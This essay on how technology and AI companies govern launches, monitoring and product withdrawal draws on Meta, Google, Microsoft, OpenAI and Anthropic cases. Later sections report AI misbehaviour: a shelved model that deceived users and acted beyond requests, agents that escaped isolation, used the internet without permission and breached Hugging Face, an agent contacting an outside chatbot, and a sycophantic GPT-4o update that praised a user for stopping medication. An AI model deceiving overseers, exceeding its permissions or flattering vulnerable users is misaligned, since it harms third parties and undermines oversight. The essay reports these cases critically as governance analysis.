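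Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, wrote in January 2025, after leaving the company, that even a laboratory that wants to act responsibly faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, and that this pushes everyone to speed up. His account explains the incentive but is weaker evidence of what OpenAI did in any particular launch.

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its frontier safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. One company's restraint does prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, but a second dangerous model can still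 add to the harm, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. Each company also judges for itself how dangerous its rival's model is, and has an incentive to find it dangerous because that would let it launch its own model sooner. Having an outside body make this judgement for all companies would remove that conflict of interest.

### Paying people for safety

If pay pushes staff towards engagement, one reform is to pay them for safety as well. Microsoft has tried this for cybersecurity. After hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts through its systems, the company announced in 2024 that a third of the individual part of its top executives' bonuses would depend on their security work.

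The reform would help most with decisions like that of the messaging manager, who currently gains nothing from adding a warning. It would do less if safety counted for 5% of her bonus and growth for 50%. It also needs to cover the people who control the product, because a bonus for the safety team alone rewards people who already want the change.

The main danger is that people improve the safety metric without improving safety. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For instance, the US workplace safety regulator has warned that prizes for teams without injuries can discourage workers from reporting injuries.

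Technology companies also have many ways to improve a safety metric without making teenagers safer. If a bonus depends on fewer user complaints, a team can make the complaint form harder to find. Béjar testified that only about 1% of people with bad experiences on Instagram completed a report, so there may be few reports left to discourage. A team paid to reduce rule-breaking posts can ask for narrower rules, and a team paid to remove more of them can focus on easy cases, such as spam.

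Regular surveys of users, like the one Béjar worked on, are harder to manipulate if someone outside the product team writes the questions and chooses the sample. Companies can also combine several measures, or let a committee judge an executive's work as a whole, as Microsoft's board does. A committee's judgment is harder to game than a formula, but its members may be lenient toward colleagues. For rare, severe harms, it is probably better to reward people for things they control, such as fixing known weaknesses on time, than for a year without reported victims.

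### Giving safety metrics equal standing

Another proposal is to stop launches over safety metrics as readily as over engagement metrics. A company that blocks a change over an unexplained 1% fall in sessions should also block one over an unexplained rise in unwanted contact.

Suppose a messaging option raises the share of teenagers who receive unwanted sexual advances in a week from 13% to 15%, and the company tests it by surveying teenagers with and without the option. A common rule would block the launch only if the survey showed a statistically significant rise. With 1,000 teenagers in each group, the test would miss a rise this large about three times in four. A product team could therefore make a harmful feature more likely to pass by surveying fewer people.

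The company could remove that temptation by reversing the burden of proof and requiring the team to show, with 95% confidence, that any rise is smaller than half a percentage point. If the option had no effect, the team would need about 35,000 teenagers in each group to have an even chance of passing. Surveying that many is reasonable for a feature that lets strangers contact millions of children, though it would be a lot for a new button.

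Too many safety guardrails would produce frequent false alarms. If a company checked 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A few well-chosen metrics, with a second test whenever one fails, would work better.

Equal standing doesn't settle what executives should do when a change improves safety but reduces engagement, as private accounts did. They should decide how much engagement they would give up for a given reduction in harm, and write it down before they see the results. Meta could have said in 2019 how many daily users it would give up to prevent a million unwanted messages, and which kinds of message counted. A real obstacle is that lawyers will advise against creating such a document, which would be uncomfortable to write and look even worse in court.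 But Meta's leaders made the trade-off in 2020 anyway, and writing down the terms would have let its directors or a regulator challenge them before the decision harmed teenagers.

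## Deciding on a launch: advice, veto and override

When reviewers object to a launch that the product team wants, the company's decision rule determines who decides and what happens if neither side can prove its case. Proof is often missing because short tests miss rare harms and few companies wait for longer tests.

### Five decision rules

Suppose reviewers believe that letting users message teenagers will help groomers, but their only evidence is a few alarming scenarios and the opinion of a child-protection worker.

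If the reviewers can only advise, the product manager considers their advice and decides whether to launch. The feature launches unless the reviewers persuade someone who wants it. The company keeps any memo they wrote, but often has no record of why the manager rejected it. Reviewers who lose several times in a row tend to soften their memos or save their objections for the worst cases.

Joint sign-off requires approval from several functions, such as legal, privacy, policy and safety. This shifts the burden to the product team, which has to satisfy all of them. The record lists names and dates, so it shows who approved the feature but seldom what they checked. Joint sign-off fails when each function looks only at its own subject. It can also fail near a deadline, when the one function still refusing has to justify the delay to everyone else.

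Some companies might give the head of safety a veto that only the chief executive can lift. The product team then has to make its case to the chief executive, so it is clear who is responsible for any override. But the chief executive also sets the growth targets, so a head of safety who expects to be overridden may never use the veto. The veto also doesn't help when the chief executive wants the launch.

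If only the board can lift a safety team's veto, the chief executive cannot override it alone. Whoever wants to launch must persuade the board, and a court can demand the minutes. But directors meet only a few times a year and know mostly what executives tell them, so the rule suits a handful of big decisions, such as lowering the minimum age for users. It also fails if the chief executive controls the board.

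A company can decide whether to launch by setting limits before anyone sees the test results. Reviewers bear the burden of proof if tests must show harm to block the launch, and the product team bears it if tests must rule out harm. Either way, the record of the decision is unusually clear, because anyone can compare the result with the limit. The rule fails when the product causes a kind of harm that nobody set a limit for, or when the company changes a limit because it would hold up the launch.

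### Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters

In October 2019, after public criticism, Instagram temporarily banned camera filters that imitated cosmetic surgery. Executives then argued for months about whether to keep the ban. The evidence on this case is fairly strong because most of it is sworn testimony and internal emails that lawyers showed to juries.

Meta consulted 18 experts, who advised that Instagram's beauty filters could harm teenage girls, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* These experts were most likely outsiders. Hinchliffe calls them Meta's "own panel", which could mean staff, but lawsuits that US states filed in 2023 describe consultations with independent experts about the filters. Facebook also commissioned a study from the University of Chicago, which suggested that beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health (Luciano-Adams,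 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*).

Instagram's policy, communications and wellbeing teams wanted to keep the ban on cosmetic beauty filters while they gathered more data. Nick Clegg warned that if the company lifted it, "we would - rightly - be accused of putting growth over responsibility," according to a Reuters report in *The Express Tribune*. Several executives still opposed the filters in 2020 and planned to confront Mark Zuckerberg about them, according to emails described in *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears* (Hughes, 2026). The states allege that a meeting planned for that April to discuss the ban never took place.

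Zuckerberg lifted the ban. Users could again make and use filters that altered their faces. Meta would not create or recommend such filters itself, and it still prohibited filters that overtly promoted surgery. One employee, a mother of two, told Zuckerberg by email that she would support the decision but wanted to state "for the record" that she thought it was wrong.

Zuckerberg has explained the decision under oath at least twice. In February 2026, he told jurors in Los Angeles that removing the filters completely would have been "paternalistic". In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched the following month, he said he cared a lot about not cracking down on how people express themselves, and that he had found none of the anecdotal examples to be "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

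Both reasons have some merit. Adults can alter their faces in many other apps, and 18 expert opinions are weaker evidence than a good experiment. But the ban was already in force, and the teams that supported it were asking for time to collect the kind of data that Zuckerberg found lacking. Keeping the ban for another six months would have done users little harm. By requiring clear evidence of harm before he would keep it, he put the burden of proof on the objectors, and they lost because the research was incomplete. The emails also compared the options by their effect on user growth, which was not among the reasons he gave the juries.

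In effect, everyone below Zuckerberg could only advise. Joint sign-off would have kept the ban, because three teams opposed lifting it. A veto that the chief executive could lift would have led to the same decision, with only the paperwork changed.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed chatbots to talk romantically with children and to tell a child that their "youthful form is a work of art". It did not allow them to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, which suggests that someone had thought about where to draw the line.

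Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with company policy. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. If the examples did contradict Meta's policy, then its lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved a text that broke its rules.

Reviewers can approve a harmful policy without being careless or callous. A lawyer may check whether the text exposes the company to lawsuits, an engineer whether contractors can apply it consistently, and a policy specialist whether it fits the rules for human users. All three can approve it in good faith without asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a 12-year-old. Reviewers also take reassurance from earlier signatures. By the time the document reaches the ethicist, several departments have accepted it, and refusing would mean telling them all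 that they missed something.

Extra signatures help only if people keep reading as though theirs were the only one. Suppose a reviewer who knows that nobody else will check has a 90% chance of noticing a terrible passage, so it gets through one time in ten. If five people sign instead, and each relies on the others and skims, with a 20% chance of noticing, the passage gets through about a third of the time (0.8⁵). If all five had kept even a 50% chance, it would have got through only 3% of the time.

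After several people sign off, each can say that they approved only their own part, and the product team can say that everyone approved. A company can avoid this by naming one person who approves the whole text and answers for it, and by asking everyone else to sign a specific statement, such as "I have read the sections on minors and think they are safe for a 12-year-old."

The decision may instead have come from higher up. In January 2026 Reuters reported on documents from the New Mexico case. The state says they show that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff about sexual conversations. Meta replied that the state had selected documents misleadingly and that Zuckerberg had wanted explicit companions kept away from younger users. If the state is right, the people who signed the standards may have been writing down a choice he had already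 made.

### Bard and the Bing test in India

In March 2023 Google released Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, even though two of the company's reviewers had recommended against it. They thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. *The New York Times* reported that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, had changed their risk evaluation before the release, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks.

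Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, not a product, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. Google said the debate led it to release Bard as a limited experiment, with safeguards and warnings.

Gennai was entitled to disagree with two members of staff, and she may have been right about the risks. But she could have left their evaluation as it was and attached her own, so that executives would have seen that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch and their manager didn't. Her reply also reveals a gap in Google's rule. If reviewers lose their say when a release is called an experiment, a product team in a hurry has a good reason to call its release an experiment, even though the public can use it either way.

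The other case involves the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, using the still unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4, but confirmed Kokotajlo's account after the article appeared.

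Nobody had to override the Deployment Safety Board, because Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on. A veto works much better if the release system blocks a new model from running until its approval is on file. An engineer could still bypass this check, but would have to do it deliberately and would leave a trace.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has published its procedure in more detail than most companies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

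At OpenAI, staff run automated tests before a launch and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study, for instance by human experts. If the model is rated High, staff write a second report that describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest changes.

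At OpenAI, the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end.

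This is mostly an advice-only rule, combined with limits fixed in advance. It avoids the weakness of Meta's chatbot standards because one person is responsible for the decision. It should also leave a good record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to let employees request a summary. The main weakness is that a member who keeps recommending against launches depends on the executives they have disappointed for another term. The board's power to reverse a decision is also less useful after a launch, especially if someone has already used the model to help build a weapon.

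OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Staff must write down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. But the framework does not change who makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at two points, before a model leaves its isolated research environment for use by staff and before it goes to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The group has the final say on one question, which is whether to tell the public about a safety incident when staff disagree.

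### A launch that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond users' requests without checking back. The Associated Press described the decision as a delay. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

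The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than any published procedure, because OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month. In April 2025, by contrast, it released an update to GPT-4o that some of its own testers thought felt slightly off, and had to withdraw it within days. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended stopping Astra or leaders had already made up their minds, so the case doesn't show that the group can win an argument against the chief executive.

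Several things also made this launch easier to stop. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers already had a strong model. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model's main attraction was its ability to do more without human help, and few businesses want an unsupervised assistant that deceives them. The company was also under pressure after a research model broke out of its isolated environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI announced the decision, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because an agent in training had found a way to contact an outside chatbot.

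In this case, safety and sales considerations favored roughly the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that mainly endangers other people.

### Do limits fixed in advance hold?

GPT-6 Astra came closer to such a test. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The monitoring site ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet done so.

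On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it disclosed that it had stopped one form of training on its latest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which accompanied the release, is dated 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

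The limit had some effect. OpenAI told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion, interrupted its work and added monitoring that Constantin says has a computing overhead of about 20%. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rewrite was no surprise. But the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided what was adequate when it already had a finished model. If it had set the standard in 2025, outsiders could have checked whether Astra's safeguards met it.

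OpenAI can also move a fixed limit through the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model. The clause puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which also decides whether it has met that burden. A company can also stop tracking a danger altogether. The 2025 version dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through its usage policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unpersuasive. He also cited output from o3, an OpenAI model, that called the argument strategically unconvincing and recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject of research.

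In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went further by dropping a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had required it to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures, whatever competitors did. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It also said that telling when a model has crossed a threshold had been harder than expected, and that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and safety plans, and to delay development in narrower circumstances, for instance if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

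Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that danger might now grow gradually without setting off an alarm. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, gave the dropped commitment as one of its reasons.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when pausing would hurt the company's business, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. A promise to pause if named rivals also paused would have addressed the worry about competition while still binding Anthropic.

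OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards work before they continue, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't yet specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass them. Shared limits would be harder for one company to rewrite under pressure, but only if somebody outside the companies can check the results.

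### The case for a binding veto

Some practitioners at Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted the strongest of these rules, a veto that nobody could overrule. They argued that companies too often reject advice when following it would cost money. Under a binding veto, the product team would have to bring reviewers in early and satisfy them, because it could not appeal their decision.

Opponents object that letting reviewers block a launch gives power to people who aren't responsible for any product. Reviewers have a reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed for approving a harmful feature but not for blocking a good one. The messaging option might let a bullied teenager reach a trained volunteer, but a reviewer who blocked it would never hear from the teenagers it could have helped. Product managers might also stop thinking about safety, since they could say that checking was someone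 else's job.

A safety reviewer with no responsibility for schedule or cost has little reason to avoid delaying a launch, but a product manager's incentives are no better, because the manager answers for growth and hardly ever for harm. Other industries have sometimes wanted such reviewers. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Three years later, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the risk from falling foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why. The two objectors did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

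Discovery came back safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But everyone knew who had objected, who had decided and why. Technology companies could adopt this approach more easily than an absolute veto. For example, the head of safety could block a launch for two weeks, but only over a short list of severe or irreversible harms, such as adults contacting children or help with weapons. After that, the chief executive could lift the block by sending written reasons, with the objection, to a committee of the board. To find out whether reviewers are too cautious, the company could later release some of the blocked features to small groups of adults and measure what happens.

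This would not have prevented most of the failures described above. Meta's chief ethicist approved the chatbot standards, the reviewers' own manager changed the Bard evaluation, and Microsoft never asked the Deployment Safety Board. It might have made a difference with the filters. Zuckerberg could still have lifted the ban, but he would have had to explain in writing in 2020 why he would not wait for the data. Meta's directors would also have read the objections years before a jury did.

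## Monitoring after launch and withdrawing a product

Before launch, a company tests a product on a small share of its eventual users. Some harms appear only after launch, so the company needs a way to notice and stop them. Large firms do this well for app crashes, which show up within minutes and which nobody disputes are a problem. Other harms emerge slowly, and sometimes users like the product that causes them.

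### From staged release to withdrawal

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. An option that lets strangers message teenagers might go to 1% of teenagers in one country, then to 10%, then to everyone. This limits how many people a mistake can hurt, provided each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear. Three days, for example, is too short to learn much about grooming.

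In July 2026 OpenAI described a case where a limited release worked. Staff using an internal model that could work alone for very long periods saw unwanted behaviour that the usual tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. This is still learning by trial and error, an approach the policy researcher David Robinson has criticised, but the limited release exposed few people to the unwanted behaviour.

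As a feature reaches more users, staff watch complaints, survey answers and police requests. Complaints alone are a poor guide. On Instagram, for example, very few users who have a bad experience finish reporting it. A company can learn more by continuing the A/B test after launch, withholding the feature from a small random group for a year and surveying users with and without it.

The company also needs thresholds that trigger action, so that staff don't have to debate after every bad week whether the numbers are meaningful. For the messaging option, it might stop widening access if unwanted contact rises by a tenth compared with the group without it, and turn the option off after one credible report that an adult used it to meet a child.

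Turning a feature off is usually easy, because engineers build new features with an off switch. An on-call safety specialist should be able to use it without anyone's permission, but turning the feature back on should require approval from a senior person outside the product team. Wrongly delaying a pause can do much more harm than pausing by mistake, which typically loses a few days of usage. A pause does more harm when people depend on the product, so the specialist should also be able to restrict a feature without removing it.

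Companies tend to withdraw products late. After launch, a safety measure that reduces engagement lowers a figure that managers have already reported to their bosses, whereas before launch the loss is only a forecast. Withdrawal can also look like an admission of fault, and users may object. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

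After an incident, a review should establish when the first warning appeared, who saw it and why they didn't act. The review should be led by someone who did not approve the launch, because whoever approved it has a reason to conclude that nobody could have known.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The main source is OpenAI's own statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but it is more useful than most company statements because OpenAI admits mistakes in it.

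The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. The company released the new version on the strength of the test results, despite the testers' unease.

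OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted screenshots in which the chatbot praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI said the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

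The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the GPT‑4o update's flattery, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like being flattered. The same kind of ratings had also helped to train the model. A slower release would probably have helped more. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so releasing the update to just 1% of them for a week would have reached up to five million people, some of whom would surely have posted screenshots of the flattering replies.

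On 2 May OpenAI announced changes to its launch criteria. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results were good. It would also test for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The first change matters most, because it lets testers stop a launch without quantitative evidence. OpenAI's 2026 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over deception suggests it took this change seriously.

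Later reporting made the original decision look worse. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported, partly from interviews with employees, that people in the A/B test had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Staff who worked on the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the warnings came from people outside the formal testing.

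The lawsuits are mostly about GPT-4o in general. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits in November alleged that the company had released GPT-4o in 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The withdrawal of the update had a weakness, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the same model. If the plaintiffs are right, that version had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

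### Measuring whether a safety feature works

Companies also need to monitor the features they add to protect people. On 7 December 2021, the day before Adam Mosseri testified to Congress about young people's mental health, Meta published a post under his name claiming that over 90% of teenagers who set Instagram's break reminder kept it on. George Volichenko later found that 0.165% of teenagers had enabled the reminder, according to Platformer.

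Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. Suppose Instagram offers the reminder to one million teenagers:

- 0.165% of them, or 1,650, turn it on.
- 90% of those 1,650, or 1,485, keep it on.
- The 1,485 are 90% of the teenagers who chose the reminder, but only 0.15% of those who were offered it.

The first percentage measures how much the reminder's few users liked it, and the second is the largest share of teenagers it could help. Neither measures whether it helped them. If each of the 1,485 spent ten minutes less on Instagram a day, average daily use across the million would fall by less than one second.

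SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that internal documents shown to jurors gave a higher adoption rate of 1.8%. The two adoption figures may come from different dates or groups of users. Even at 1.8%, only about 16,200 of the million would keep the reminder on. Mosseri admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption. He called the rate disappointing but said it had since improved significantly.

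Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states requires the reminder to be on by default and to appear after every 15 minutes of use. Adoption will now be close to 100%, so it will no longer be a useful measure, and a teenager can dismiss a reminder in half a second. To find out whether the new version works, Meta would have to compare total use, late-night use and wellbeing between a random group who don't get the reminder and everyone who does, including those who ignore it.

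### How many strikes before removal

Platforms set thresholds for removing accounts as well as features. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified about a rule that staff allegedly called "17x". She said an account could "incur 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation" and Meta would suspend it on the seventeenth. She called this threshold very high by any measure in the industry, according to KOAA, a Colorado television station.

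The evidence is sworn testimony, but the plaintiffs suing Meta selected the passage for their brief. Meta said the allegations in the brief as a whole relied on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that Meta's current policy is to remove accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking. That may well be true, but his statement doesn't cover the previous policy or how Meta treats solicitation that nobody has identified as trafficking.

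A good reason to allow more than one strike is that detection systems make mistakes. Suppose a platform has a million honest accounts and 1,000 that solicit sex. Each honest account gets 0.02 mistaken strikes a year on average, at random, and the system catches one in ten real violations.

| Strikes before removal | Honest accounts removed in a year | Violations by each soliciting account before removal | Violations by all 1,000 |
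|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 19,800 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 200 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 3 | about 1 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 17 | 0 | 170 | 170,000 |

In this invented example, raising the limit from one strike to three saves nearly 20,000 honest accounts and allows 20,000 more violations. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the violations are. Raising it from three to 17 saves about one more honest account and allows another 140,000 violations, which is very hard to defend.

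Real mistakes are less random than this. The platform might wrongly flag a sex educator every week for the same kind of post, so a three-strike rule would remove more honest people than the table shows. To prevent this, the platform could have a person review the account after the first or second strike and suspend its messages in the meantime. For offences this serious, human review is far better than waiting for 14 more violations.

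### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Deciding when to end a safety measure can be as hard as deciding when to start one. Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook prepared emergency measures that staff called "break glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. Around the election it stopped recommending political groups, limited the spread of some live video and gave more weight to mainstream news publishers. A 2024 analysis in *Science* by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds fell by about a quarter while measures like these were in force.

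*The New York Times* reported that month that some employees wanted to keep the change to news rankings. Facebook said it had always meant the change to be temporary, and within weeks it reversed that change and several others. On 6 January 2021, a crowd that believed false claims of a stolen election attacked the US Capitol, and Facebook brought some of the changes back.

Frances Haugen, who leaked the documents that describe the measures, said Facebook had put growth ahead of safety by turning them off. The company replied that it had followed signals on its platform and advice from law enforcement, and kept some measures in place into February and beyond. Nobody can show that keeping the rest would have prevented the attack, which people organised on many platforms. Some of the measures were also blunt enough to restrict a lot of ordinary political discussion.

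Before the election, Facebook could have published the conditions for lifting its emergency measures. For example, it could have committed to keeping them until calls for violence had stayed near their normal level for a month, or until the new president took office. Either rule would have made clear in December whether the emergency was over or the company was just tired of the measures' drawbacks.

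### The Hugging Face breach

AI developers also have to monitor models they have not released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The first warning had come in late May, when an internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation into a related problem, but the people in charge of it did not know what the team had seen. They made some fixes, and the tests resumed.

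The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible at the time of the disclosure and had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. OpenAI linked it to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July.

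OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it knew, but it should have known sooner. It already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work that staff considered riskiest, chiefly training runs and internal use of advanced models. This left a gap in monitoring where staff did not expect trouble, much as triage before a launch leaves gaps in review.

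OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators had agreed to cover only 26 June to 13 July and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They also relied heavily on AI to review the material. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why managers missed the May warning. Evaluators with standing access would not have to negotiate such limits after an incident.

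OpenAI shut down the research model that was mainly responsible. After a two-week training pause in the summer and another pause in September, it resumed training its most advanced models in October, this time without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By November it was monitoring all internal use of models that had access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

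The most interesting new safeguard is that, for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of how the company decided on the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff may still feel pressure to declare alerts false, especially if alerts are frequent, so it would help if OpenAI published how many severe alerts occur and how many lead to a pause.

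### Mandatory incident reporting

Nobody outside OpenAI had a clear right to be told about the Hugging Face breach. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

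*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Often nobody can tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. The paper proposes a lower threshold for a short first notice, with more detail to follow, and powers for officials to demand answers.

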